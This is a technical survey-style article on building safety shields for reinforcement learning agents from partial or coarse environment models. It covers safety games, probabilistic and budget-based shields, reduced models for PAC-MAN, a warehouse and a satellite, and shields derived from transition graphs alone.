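# Building safety shields for reinforcement learning from partial knowledge and coarse models

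## What a shield needs to know about its environment

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Trial and error is a poor way to learn to avoid accidents, such as flying a drone into a building. A designer can add a penalty for crashes, but the agent has to crash before it can learn from the penalty, and even a fully trained agent may choose an unsafe action.

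A shield is a component that, in each state, allows the agent only those actions that are safe under a model of the environment. It works from the first step of training and stays in place afterwards. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer and colleagues, 2025) compares shielding with two other ways of making agents safer, engineering the reward and adding a second cost function. Unlike these, a shield provides a formal guarantee. The guarantee depends on the model, so someone has to supply one before the agent takes its first step. Most shielding methods assume that this person knows all the dynamics that matter for safety, but *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is seldom true in practice. More often, experts can write down only some of these dynamics. The incomplete model from which they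 compute the first shield is called the starting model.

The standard mathematical description of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state s and action a, a probability distribution P(s, a) over next states. A reward function assigns a number to each transition. The agent follows a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. The goal of learning is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, where later rewards count for less. The agent is not given P and can only sample from it by acting.

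A safety specification, separate from the reward, defines what is unsafe. It is usually a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds to "and", "or" and "not" a few operators about time, such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step"). Such a formula is a safety specification only if every run that violates it has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, that no continuation can repair. "The drone never collides" meets this condition, but "the drone eventually reaches its destination" does not, because a drone that has not yet arrived might still do so later. The restriction matters for shielding because a rule of the second kind gives no definite moment at which a shield has to step in, and the shield may intervene too early, when the agent would have met the goal without help.

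Engineers can place the shield before or after the agent. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. This is easy with some common learning algorithms, which have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield replaces only the agent's unsafe choices, so it also works with an agent that has finished learning or one that wasn't designed for a shield. Replacing actions complicates training, because the reward comes from an action the agent didn't choose. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) considers either penalizing the action the agent proposed or crediting it with the reward from the replacement. With either method, the shield has to stay on after training, because the final policy may still propose unsafe actions.

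### The safety game

A shield has to block actions that break the rule immediately and also keep the system out of every state from which a violation is unavoidable. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, because once the next action could take it over, it may have no safe action left. Engineers find these states by solving a safety game.

In the game, the agent picks an action, and then the environment, as its opponent, picks any next state that the model lists as possible after that action. The game does not use probabilities, so a next state with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as a likely one. Many rules depend on the past ("keep the valve open for three seconds"), so each game state pairs a model state with the state of a small automaton that tracks how far the rule has progressed.

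Write Post(s, a) for the set of states that may follow action a in state s. The computation starts with W₀, the set of all game states that are not yet violations. Each round keeps only those states in which the agent still has a move that surely stays inside:

Wᵢ₊₁ = { s in Wᵢ : some action a has Post(s, a) ⊆ Wᵢ }

Each round deletes the states in which every action has a possible successor outside the current set. A deletion may leave another state with no action that is sure to stay in the set, so the rounds repeat until one deletes nothing. The remaining set W is the winning region. In each state s of W, the shield allows exactly the actions a with Post(s, a) ⊆ W.

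Alechina and Logan's lecture slides, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, give a small example with three states, 0, 1 and 2, and two actions, "stay" and "go". State 2 is the violation. In state 1, the environment can move to state 2 after either action, so the first round deletes state 1. In state 0, "stay" always remains in 0, so the second round deletes nothing and the winning region is {0}. The shield allows only "stay" there because "go" could lead to a violation later, even though it would not cause one immediately.

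Könighofer and colleagues do the same computation from the opposite side. They start with the violations and work backwards, adding dangerous states until there are no more to add. Both methods take time linear in the size of the game. But the game can be large because, as Alechina and Logan note, the size of the automaton for a temporal formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. Rules of practical interest are often short enough that this isn't a problem.

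### A worked example: the water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve to keep the heater's energy use low. The designers do not know how energy use depends on the water level, so the agent must learn it. The designers do know that between 0 and 1 litre leaves the tank each second. They also know that between 1 and 2 litres enter each second when the valve is open, and none when it is shut.

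The specification has four parts. Two of them, G(level > 0) and G(level < 100), keep the level within bounds. The other two protect the valve from wear by requiring it to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The rule for closing is G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close), which means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must also be closed at the two steps after that. The rule for opening is the same with "open" and "close" exchanged.

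The designers' starting model is an abstraction, a smaller model in which each state stands for a set of real states. It divides the water level into cells of one litre. With the valve closed, the water stays in its cell or drops by one. With the valve open, it stays or rises by one or two, and it cannot drop because the inflow is at least 1 litre and the outflow at most 1. The abstraction leaves out energy and the probabilities of these changes. It has 100 cells, and the automaton for the specification has six states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds, or three or more. Together they give 600 pairs. Two further states bring the total to 602. One stands for all violations, and the other stands for any behaviour that the abstraction rules out, which the game counts as a win for the agent.

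The interesting deletions happen near the edges. The automaton treats any level below 1 litre as running dry. When the tank is in the 1-litre cell and its valve has been closed for one or two seconds, opening the valve would break the three-second rule, and leaving it closed may let the water fall into the 0-litre cell. Both actions can fail, so the first round deletes these states. The second round deletes the state in the 2-litre cell where the valve has been closed for one second. The valve has to stay closed, and the water may then drop to 1 litre with the valve closed for two seconds, a state the first round deleted. Later rounds delete nothing more at this end of the tank.

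Suppose the tank holds 3 litres and the valve has been open long enough that the agent may change it. This state is safe because the agent can leave the valve open, and an open valve cannot lower the level. But closing the valve could take the level to 2 litres, then 1, then 0, before the agent may legally reopen it. Alshiekh and colleagues show this losing path in their excerpt of the game, and the shield blocks "close" at 3 litres because of it. The level might hold steady for a second and keep the tank from running empty, but this isn't guaranteed. At 4 litres, the worst case after three seconds is 1 litre, and the agent can then open the valve in time. This is why, as the paper reports, the shield has the valve opened when the water gets too low and keeps it open until the level is at least 4 litres.

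The upper limit follows from the same reasoning. A newly opened valve has to stay open for three seconds, which may add 6 litres if the inflow is at its maximum and nobody draws water. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the level could then pass 99, which the automaton already treats as an overflow.

The agent is free to look for the way to run the heater that uses the least energy between these limits. Computing the shield took less than a second. Agents with and without a shield all reached an optimal policy, but the shielded ones did so considerably sooner. The comparison favours shielding in one respect, because the tank's two dangers are easy to describe and separate from the energy problem.

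### Why a rough model can still give a firm guarantee

A shield that is safe in the model is also safe in reality if the model allows every behaviour of the real environment. The guarantee for the tank's shield depends on this condition and does not require knowing the actual flow in any given second, which the designers did not know. A shield is sound when its safety guarantee holds in the real environment, given its stated assumptions, and this condition is the basic assumption.

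Alshiekh and colleagues state the condition using an observer function, which maps each real state to the label that the shield reads, such as a range of water levels. The abstraction must accept the sequence of labels and actions from any real run. The proof starts with the game in the winning region W. If the agent takes an allowed action, all successors in the model lie in W. By the condition, the real successor is one of them, so the game stays in W. Since W contains no violation and each of its states has at least one allowed action, the run can continue forever without breaking the rule. Control theorists use a closely related idea called a simulation relation. *Memoryless concretization relation* (2024), for example, uses such a relation to carry properties over from an abstract controlled system to the concrete one.

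The argument applies only if the run begins inside W, the model includes everything that can really happen, and the label is correct. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield cannot make up for a vision system that misclassifies an object.

The model may, however, include transitions that cannot happen. Suppose an engineer is unsure about an action and adds one more possible successor as a precaution. A state survives a round if some action has all its successors inside the current set. The extra successor can make an action fail this test, but it can never make a failing action pass. Each round therefore keeps no state that it would have removed before, so the winning region cannot grow and the shield cannot allow any new actions. Uncertainty that the engineer includes in the model this way can make the shield more restrictive, but not less safe.

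How much missing knowledge restricts a shield depends on what is unknown, as two variations on the tank (not in the paper) illustrate. If the designers could promise only that the inflow stays below 3 litres per second instead of 2, three seconds could add 9 litres, and the shield would forbid opening the valve above 90 instead of 93. This would barely restrict the agent. If they could promise only that the outflow stays below 2 litres per second instead of 1, the environment could drain a litre per second even with the valve open. No action at any level would then be safe for long, and the rounds would delete every state, leaving no shield even though the real tank might be manageable. In such a case, Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirement as the practical solution. Another option is to learn more about the outflow.

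Permissiveness measures this loss by how many of the safe actions the shield allows. In *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, a forerunner of shielding, Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) compared sets of allowed behaviour by their permissiveness. They called a winning strategy maximally permissive if it includes all winning strategies, and let a learning algorithm search inside it for the best one. Safety games are convenient here because the single local rule of never moving from a winning state to a losing one captures every winning strategy, a known result that *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) restates.

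The shield from the safety game is as permissive as any safe shield can be, but only relative to its model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove this by constructing, for each action the shield blocks, another MDP that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which the action would bring a nonzero chance of violation whatever the agent did next. Each block is therefore necessary given the available knowledge, though it may be unnecessary in the actual environment. For example, if the real valve never delivered more than 1.5 litres per second, opening it at 94 litres would be harmless, because three seconds would add at most 4.5 litres. The shield would still block that action until someone improved the model.

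### Surely safe and probably safe

All this concerns shields that make a violation impossible. In many settings that is too much to ask. A drone cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically, and a model in which any sensor may fail at any moment will often leave no safe action. Probabilistic shields accept a small risk instead. Let rₕ(s, a) be the lowest probability of a violation within h steps that the agent can still achieve after it takes action a in state s. One can compute it backwards from the end of the horizon:

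rₕ(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · min over a′ of rₕ₋₁(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over next states s′ and any violating state counts as risk 1. The shield allows an action if this risk is at most a threshold ε. If no action passes, it needs a fallback, for instance to allow only the safest actions or to brake or land. The horizon is finite for a good reason: over unlimited time, an event with a small chance at every step will happen sooner or later, and the shield would become almost as strict as one that tolerates no risk.

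Könighofer and colleagues compared risk thresholds ε, with a horizon of 20 steps, in a small simulated world where a drone delivers packages among buildings and the wind has a 5% chance of pushing it off course. With ε = 0, which allowed no risk, the drone took a long way around the buildings and ended with a lower reward. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between them, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone, and learned faster than both the unshielded drone and the drone with ε = 0.

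The drawback is a weaker guarantee than the threshold suggests, because the shield accounts only for future risk and not for risks the agent has already taken. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, the limit is a 10% chance of violation within four steps, and a policy meets it as long as it takes a certain risky action at most once. At each step, taking that action once and then acting cautiously would meet the limit if earlier risks are ignored. The shield therefore allows the action every time, and an agent that keeps choosing it exceeds the limit.

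Better shield design cannot remove the difficulty entirely. When no risk is tolerated, the classical shield is both safe and maximally permissive, but *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any risk threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there are MDPs where no shield is both. In the paper's five-state example, the agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, each room offers a safe action and a disastrous one, and the permitted risk is 50%. A policy that takes the disastrous action in one room and the safe action in the other meets the limit, but a policy that takes the disastrous action in both always ends in disaster. When the agent is about to take the disastrous action in one room, the shield cannot determine from that run what the agent would have done in the other. A shield that allows the disastrous action in both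 rooms is therefore unsafe, and one that forbids it in either room blocks a policy that was within the limit.

To be surely safe, a shield needs only a list of what can happen, whereas a probably safe shield needs probabilities, which are usually harder to obtain. A form of the inclusion condition still applies. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute a shield for a set of transition probabilities, and it is sound if the true probabilities lie in the set. Such a shield is called robust because it must judge each action by the worst case in the set. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an action with a risk between 10% and 30% when the limit is 20%. A robust shield blocks the action. An optimistic shield, which uses the best case, allows it, giving up the guarantee for a chance to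 learn the actual risk.

### What a starting model can contain

Partial knowledge comes in several forms. Experts may know which variables affect safety and model only those. They may know the transition graph, which records the possible next states after each action, but not the probabilities. They may be able to bound each probability from above and below, which gives an interval MDP, or to write the probabilities as formulas in a few unknown parameters shared by many states, which gives a parametric MDP. For a physical system, they may know limits on speeds, forces or flows. If the state is continuous, they may cover it with a grid and reason about whole cells. A single model can combine several of these, as the tank model does with its flow limits and one-litre cells.

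The same two questions arise for each of them. The first is how coarse the model can be before the shield blocks so many actions that the agent can no longer do its job, as happened with the tank when the bound on the outflow rose from 1 litre per second to 2. The second is what happens when the model is wrong, so that the real environment does something the model excludes and the proof of safety no longer applies.

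## Modelling only the part of the environment that matters for safety

Much of what an agent must know to do its job well is irrelevant to whether it causes an accident. A taxi needs to know which passengers are still waiting, but its risk of hitting another car depends on where the cars are and how they move. An expert who can describe only the cars can still write a starting model, because computing the shield requires nothing else. The formula for the risk rₕ(s, a) contains transition probabilities and a label marking each state as a violation or not, but no rewards.

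The expert can also leave out progress on the task, provided that it does not affect how anything moves. This shrinks the model more. Suppose the taxi earns a reward only for its first visit to each of 40 addresses. A full model has to record which addresses the taxi has visited. Each address doubles the number of states, so 40 addresses multiply it by about a trillion. A shield against collisions does not need this record. Leaving out such details yields the safety-relevant fragment, the part of the environment model that affects whether the safety specification holds.

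### From a map to a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to an agent that shares a map with opponents it cannot control. The main test was PAC-MAN, an arcade game in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase the player.

The designer first represents the map as a graph, with positions as nodes and possible moves as edges. Edges can have tokens, and the agent receives a reward when it takes an edge whose token is active. The token can then switch off. In PAC-MAN, each dot is a token. The agent learns from the tokens, but the shield's model omits them.

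The map shows where a ghost can go, but not where it is likely to go. Jansen and colleagues estimate this by observing each ghost in small mazes. They assume that a ghost's choice depends on roughly where PAC-MAN is and not on the exact position. They therefore divide the maze, as seen from the ghost, into zones such as near or far and north or south. Let h(e, c) be the number of times the ghost took edge e while PAC-MAN was in zone c. The estimated probability that a ghost at node v takes edge e is then

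h(e, c) / Σ h(e′, c)

where the sum runs over all edges e′ that leave v. For example, if a ghost at some junction went north 80 times out of 100 while PAC-MAN was near and to the north, the model gives that move a probability of 0.8. Zones reduce the amount of data needed, and they let the designer carry the learned behaviour over to larger mazes.

Placing these ghosts on the map gives the safety-relevant MDP. Each state records the positions of PAC-MAN and all the ghosts, and whose turn it is. PAC-MAN's moves always succeed, so only the ghosts' moves are probabilistic. For the classic maze, this MDP has roughly 10¹² states, compared with about 10⁵⁰ for the full model with the dots.

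A model checker, a program that computes how likely a model is to satisfy a temporal formula, then computes the risk rₕ(s, a) of each action, which here is the risk that a ghost catches PAC-MAN within the horizon. Let opt(s) be the smallest risk among the actions in s. For a threshold δ between 0 and 1, the shield allows an action if

δ · rₕ(s, a) ≤ opt(s)

With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows every action. With δ = 0.5 it allows actions that are at most twice as risky as the safest one. The shield always allows the safest action, whereas a fixed limit on risk could block every action.

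The drawback is that the risk the shield tolerates varies from state to state. With δ = 0.5, it allows actions with up to 2% risk when the safest action has 1%, but up to 80% when PAC-MAN is cornered and the safest action has 40%. If some action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any. Jansen and colleagues also lower δ temporarily when the agent stops making progress.

### Results in PAC-MAN and a warehouse

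Jansen and colleagues looked only ten steps ahead, partly because errors in the learned ghost behaviour accumulate over longer horizons. To keep the computation manageable, they analysed states separately, ignored ghosts too far away to reach PAC-MAN in time, and calculated the risk from each ghost individually before combining the results. Analysing the largest maze still took about five and a half hours on one processor core.

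The experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The agent was a simple learner whose only inputs were the distance to the nearest dot and whether a ghost was about to catch it. It trained for 300 games, gaining 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and losing 1 point per step and 500 when a ghost caught it.

| Maze | Average score without shield | Average score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
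|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

With four ghosts, the shield kept PAC-MAN alive for longer but did not help it win. PAC-MAN averaged 340 points after a 500-point penalty, so it typically collected more than 80 dots before a ghost caught it. Jansen and colleagues attribute the losses to the shield's horizon, because looking ten steps ahead is not enough to avoid being surrounded by three or four ghosts.

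Treating the ghosts separately probably contributed too. If PAC-MAN is in a corridor with a ghost at each end, it could escape the left ghost by running right and the right ghost by running left, so each ghost on its own poses little danger. Combining the two small risks gives another small risk, even though PAC-MAN is trapped. The safety-relevant MDP contains both ghosts, so this problem comes from the shortcut of treating them separately.

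In a second test, the agent was a forklift collecting packages in a warehouse among other forklifts. They all had to deliver to the same exit, so the most dangerous crossings were those nearest to it. Jansen and colleagues computed a shield for these crossings only. The agent finished 16% of its runs successfully with no shield, 31% with the two nearest crossings shielded and 71% with eight. Its average score rose from −186 to −28 and then to 420. Shielding more crossings made little further difference. An expert who knows where accidents happen can therefore further reduce the computation needed by shielding only those places.

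### When a reduced model is exact

Leaving out a variable merges all the states that differ only in that variable. The reduced model is exact if the merged states are interchangeable as far as safety is concerned. Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021), in *AlwaysSafe*, state the condition for models that measure danger by a cost. For a shield, safety labels take the place of costs, and two states s and t may belong to the same group only if:

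- s and t have the same safety labels, and
- for every action a and every group B, the total probability of moving into B is the same from s as from t.

The risk formula shows why this is enough. With no steps left, merged states have the same risk because their labels agree. With one more step, the risk of an action depends only on how likely it is to lead to each group and on the risk in that group. Both are the same for merged states. The same argument applies to each further step, so each action has exactly the same risk in the reduced model as in the full one, whatever the horizon. A shield that tolerates no risk uses no probabilities, so its merged states need to agree only on their labels and on which groups can come next.

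Leaving the dots out of the PAC-MAN model meets the condition as long as the ghosts ignore them. If the ghosts moved faster once few dots were left, two states with the same positions but different numbers of dots would lead to different futures, and the model would need at least a rough count of the dots. The zones, however, make the model approximate, because a ghost may behave differently when PAC-MAN is three steps away than when it is five steps away, even if both count as "near".

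Leaving out a single variable can break the condition. For example, a robot drives along a two-lane corridor with an open staircase beside the inner lane. Each move carries a 1% chance of sliding one lane towards the stairs when the floor is dry and a 20% chance when it is wet, which happens on one day in ten. An expert who leaves out wetness merges "inner lane, dry" with "inner lane, wet", although the probability of falling differs between them. The expert would most naturally give the merged state the average probability, 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. If the limit is 5% per move, the shield lets the robot use the inner lane every day, including wet days, when the risk is four times the limit.

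The model also underestimates the risk averaged over all days. A robot in the outer lane falls if it slides twice in a row. In the model, the probability of this over two moves is 2.9% × 2.9%, or about 0.08%. The true probability is 0.9 × 1% × 1% + 0.1 × 20% × 20%, or about 0.41%, which is nearly five times as high. A first slide means the floor is probably wet, which makes a second slide more likely. A model that leaves out wetness cannot represent this connection.

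The expert can repair the model by adding wetness, which doubles the number of states. If the robot cannot sense wetness, the expert can use the 20% figure everywhere and accept a stricter shield.

### Finding the variables to keep

An expert who knows which variables influence which others can work out what to keep. Simão and colleagues start with the variables that determine the cost, then add every variable that directly influences one of these under some action, and repeat this until they find no more. In the corridor example, the safety rule concerns the robot's position, and wetness influences position, so the model must include both. The robot's list of deliveries influences neither and can be left out. This procedure always gives an exact model, though not necessarily the smallest one. It may also remove nothing, as in one of their tests, where an agent walks near a cliff on a grid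 and both of its coordinates affect the cost.

AlwaysSafe is a learning algorithm built on such a model, not a shield in the strict sense. It assumes that experts supply the reduced model, and it counts a policy as safe if the expected total cost of an episode stays within a bound. A policy that chooses actions from the reduced state alone is safe from the first episode but may collect less reward, because it ignores everything the reduced model leaves out. A policy that uses the full state can collect more reward, but it may exceed the bound while the agent is still learning, even though the reduced model is exact.

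This happens in a six-state example where a costly action earns a reward in only one of two merged states. The agent reaches that state with probability 0.9, and the expected cost may be at most 0.1, so the best policy takes the action there with probability 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. If the agent does not yet know the 0.9 and optimistically assumes 0.8, it takes the action with probability 12.5%, and the expected cost rises to 0.1125, above the limit. The reduced model cannot prevent this because it does not record how often the agent is in each of the merged states. A shield that allows no risk avoids the problem because every action it permits is safe, whatever the agent's reason for choosing it.

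AlwaysSafe uses the full-state policy only if that policy would stay within the bound under every set of transition probabilities that fits the data so far. Otherwise it uses the reduced-state policy. If the full-state policy fails this test, the best version plans with a tighter bound, lowering it until the policy passes. In the two test environments where the model left something out, this version reached the optimal reward without exceeding the bound. In the cliff test, an optimistic learner without a safety model exceeded the bound for hundreds of episodes. These environments have at most 24 states, so they give little evidence of how the method scales.

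### A safety model for a satellite

A complex machine can have too many variables that affect safety to model them all. Harris and Schaub (2020) applied shielding to spacecraft in *Spacecraft Command and Control with Safety Guarantees using Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In a follow-up study that Schaub co-wrote, experts set the safety model's transition probabilities by intuition. In *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking*, Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian (2024) object that this takes extensive expertise and limits what the shield can guarantee. They chose the variables by hand but took the probabilities from a physics simulator.

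A simulated satellite photographs targets on Earth. Every three minutes it selects one of four modes: charging, slowing its reaction wheels (the spinning wheels that turn the craft), or one of two kinds of imaging. Its battery must not fall below 20%, and the wheels must not exceed 80% of their top speed. Describing the spacecraft accurately may take thousands of variables. The safety model keeps three (rotation rate, wheel speed and stored charge) and divides their values into 100 states.

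Reed and colleagues acknowledge that these variables are not enough to predict what happens next. For example, the next rotation rate also depends on how far the satellite is from pointing in the right direction. They therefore ran 10,000 simulations for each state and mode, setting omitted variables such as orientation at random, and used the resulting frequencies as probabilities. They argue that this makes the three variables sufficient, because the probabilities no longer depend on orientation. But this is the same kind of averaging that gave 2.9% in the corridor, so the probabilities are right for a random orientation but may be wrong for the satellite's actual one.

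A shield that tolerated no risk never found a safe action, so Reed and colleagues allowed a risk of 5% and tried three designs. The first checks only the next step. The second also avoids states in which no action is safe enough. The third calculates the lowest achievable risk over a longer horizon. They tested each design in 1,000 simulated missions of 90 decisions, in which the satellite had to take at least five photographs in alternating modes.

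| Policy | Task completed | Safety rule broken | Spacecraft failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the task only, no shield | 92.7% | 55.3% | 10.9% |
| Same policy with a shield added | 79–82% | 0.2–0.6% | 0% |
| Trained on task and safety, no shield | 90.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% |
| Same policy with a shield added | 85–86% | 0.4–0.9% | 0% |
| Trained with a shield in place | 62–75% | 0.2–1.2% | 0% |

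The best compromise was to include safety in the training reward and add the shield after training. Policies trained with the shield came to rely on it, and it corrected about half or more of their actions.

The three designs performed almost equally well, and violations stayed far below 5%. Reed and colleagues conclude that the probabilities in their model are too pessimistic. Averaging could have made them too optimistic or too pessimistic, and in these tests it seems to have made them too pessimistic. But the probabilities and the tests came from the same simulator, so the results do not show how the shield would perform on a real satellite that behaves differently.

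### A limit on the risk of a whole run

The delta rule and the satellite's 5% limit both apply to one decision at a time, so neither limits the total risk of a run. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive a limit on total risk from the same kind of model. Their method requires knowing only the safety dynamics, a reduced model that contains everything relevant to safety. The agent still has to learn the rewards.

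Their method gives the agent a risk budget. For each state s, the designer first computes β(s), a slight overestimate of the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. The agent starts with a budget q equal to the limit for the whole run. Each time it takes an action a, it must also assign a new budget q′(s′) to every possible next state s′, subject to two conditions:

Σ P(s, a, s′) · q′(s′) ≤ q

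q′(s′) ≥ β(s′)

The first condition prevents the agent from planning to take more risk than it has left, and the second ensures that it can still keep to its budget wherever it ends up. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the total probability of reaching an unsafe state then stays within the original limit during and after training.

Budgets also avoid the two-room problem of Heck and colleagues, where the permitted risk was 50%. Before entering, the agent could assign a budget of 100% to one room and 0% to the other, which averages 50%. It could then take the disastrous action in the first room but not in the second. The shield's decision in one room no longer depends on what the agent would have done in the other, because the agent set both budgets beforehand.

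The largest test was a Pacman maze of 15 by 19 cells with one ghost and coins to collect. Even without the coins, the model had more than 100,000 states. The shielded agent stayed within its 1% limit throughout training. Across all the tests, it clearly outperformed two standard algorithms for learning under constraints. It learned somewhat more slowly than an unshielded agent in most environments, and much more slowly in two where it had to find a safe route around lava.

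Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that the earlier method of Jansen and colleagues gives no formal guarantee for the agent's policy and may violate safety in practice. Their own guarantee depends on correct safety dynamics, and they call knowing these in advance a strong assumption.

### Building the fragment around the current state

Even a reduced model can be too large to analyse in advance. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by building only the part of the model around the current state while the agent is running. It does this in the time between decisions, such as when a robot has entered a corridor and has no choice to make until the next crossing.

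During that time, the shield works out where the other agents could be when the robot arrives. It extends each possibility by a fixed number of steps and computes the risk of each corridor the robot could take next. If another agent chooses its direction in the meantime, the shield can repeat the calculation with less uncertainty. When the robot reaches the crossing, the shield blocks the corridors that are too risky.

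The journal version, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), reports timings for a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player steers a growing snake and tries not to collide. In these tests, looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, and looking 20 steps ahead took about three seconds in the worst case. The time grows exponentially with the horizon, and near 30 steps the average exceeded ten seconds. The shield for the largest PAC-MAN maze took hours to compute with a horizon of only ten steps, although that computation covered the whole maze in advance. In 100 games of Snake after training, an agent with a 15-step shield won 96, and one without a shield won 54.

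Online shielding has no guaranteed maximum computation time, so the agent must be able to wait if the shield has not finished. It is a poor fit for tasks that require a decision at every step, because they leave almost no time for the calculation and create many more possible futures. It saves computing time and memory, but it still needs a model of how the other agents behave, so the designer must know just as much about the environment.

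### What the user has to supply

Software now automates much of the work of building a shield, but usually not the modelling. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a library that computes shields and connects them to standard reinforcement learning code. The user writes the reduced model in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems, and specifies a safety property and a risk threshold. The user also writes a function that translates each observation into a state of the model by keeping the relevant variables and discarding the rest. Whether the model is exact therefore depends on which variables the user chooses.

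Pranger and Könighofer say that building this model can take considerable effort and expertise. Their software generates it automatically only for MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid worlds whose rules are already available in code. In the generated model, any opponents always make the worst move for the agent, so nobody has to estimate their behaviour from data.

Another recent tool could help users check a model they have written. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses the same inputs, a reduced model and a safety specification, to produce decision trees that explain the shield's choices. In its example, a tree classifies a state as critical, meaning that some but not all actions are too risky, because an obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. The tree can contain only the model's variables, but an expert who sees that it bases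 braking decisions on distance alone may notice that the model leaves out whether the road is wet.

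## Shields from the transition graph alone

The shields for PAC-MAN and the satellite needed probabilities estimated from many observations or simulations. Without such data, experts can often still write down the transition graph. For example, a floor plan shows which rooms a robot can enter from a corridor, but not how often its wheels slip. The graph is enough for only some guarantees.

### What the graph settles

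Suppose a robot in a hall has to reach a loading bay and has three options. It can push a stuck door, which either opens onto the bay or stays shut. It can enter a storeroom that locks behind it, where it would be unharmed but trapped. Or it can take a ramp, which leads to the bay unless the robot falls off the edge.

If the only rule is that the robot must never fall, the transition graph is enough to build the shield, because the safety game doesn't use probabilities. The shield blocks the ramp and allows the door and the storeroom.

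The graph is also enough to enforce a stronger rule, that the robot must never fall and must reach the bay with probability one. The shield now blocks the storeroom too, because no path leads from there to the bay. It still lets the robot push the door, however rarely the door opens. If each push has a 1% chance of working, the probability that the door is still shut after 1,000 pushes is about 0.004%, and it approaches zero with further pushes.

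Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, give a short proof that this holds for any fixed policy in a finite MDP. Let n be the number of states and q the smallest transition probability above zero. If a path leads to the goal from every state, the shortest one has at most n − 1 steps, and the agent reaches the goal within that many steps with probability at least qⁿ⁻¹. The probability of still missing the goal after k such stretches is therefore at most

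(1 − qⁿ⁻¹)ᵏ

which tends to zero as k grows. The size of q affects only how long this takes. The argument fails if there are infinitely many states, because the distance to the goal may then have no upper limit. On an endless line, a walker who steps towards home 60% of the time is sure to get there. One who does so 40% of the time has only a two-in-three chance from one step away, although the graph is the same.

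A limit such as "at most a 5% risk of falling" depends on the transition probabilities. A ramp meets this limit if the robot falls 1% of the time and breaks it if the robot falls 30% of the time, but the graph is the same in both cases. The graph shows only whether the lowest achievable risk is 0, 1 or somewhere in between.

Reaching a goal with probability one is weaker than being certain to reach it. As Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) point out in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, endless runs that never reach the goal may remain possible, provided that together they have probability zero. The opponent in the safety game could keep the door shut forever, so the computation has to change. The new computation starts with all states that are not violations. Each round deletes the states with no path to the goal along actions that are sure to stay in the current set. In the example,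 the first round deletes the storeroom and the second deletes nothing. The shield allows the actions that stay in the remaining set.

The shield cannot force the agent to make progress with those actions. If the robot could also wait in the hall, it might wait forever. The guarantee therefore requires a fair agent, one that keeps trying every allowed action in any situation it keeps returning to. An agent that gives each allowed action some positive probability is fair, and most learning agents do this during training. Even with a fair agent, the graph alone gives no limit on how long the agent may take.

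The two rules also differ in how accurate the graph must be. A missing transition can break either guarantee, but a shield for avoiding bad states tolerates extra transitions, as the water tank's did. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, prove that this remains true when the agent cannot see its exact state. (One sentence in the paper reverses the condition on the graph, but the formal definition is right.) A shield for reaching a goal with probability one needs an exact graph. If the expert lists "the door opens" as a possible result of pushing, but the doorway is blocked, the shield will let the robot push forever.

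### When the agent cannot see where it is

So far the shield has known the current state. Often the agent receives only an observation that several states share, such as "wall on the left". The standard model for this is the partially observable MDP, or POMDP. If the probabilities were known, the agent could calculate how likely it is to be in each state. With only a graph, the shield can still track the set of states the agent might be in. If this set is B, the agent takes action a and then observes z, the new set is

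B′ = { s′ : s′ is in Post(s, a) for some s in B, and z is possible in s′ }

The shield allows an action only if, whatever observation follows, the agent can still satisfy the rule from the new set of possible states. That set must not contain a bad state, however unlikely the state is.

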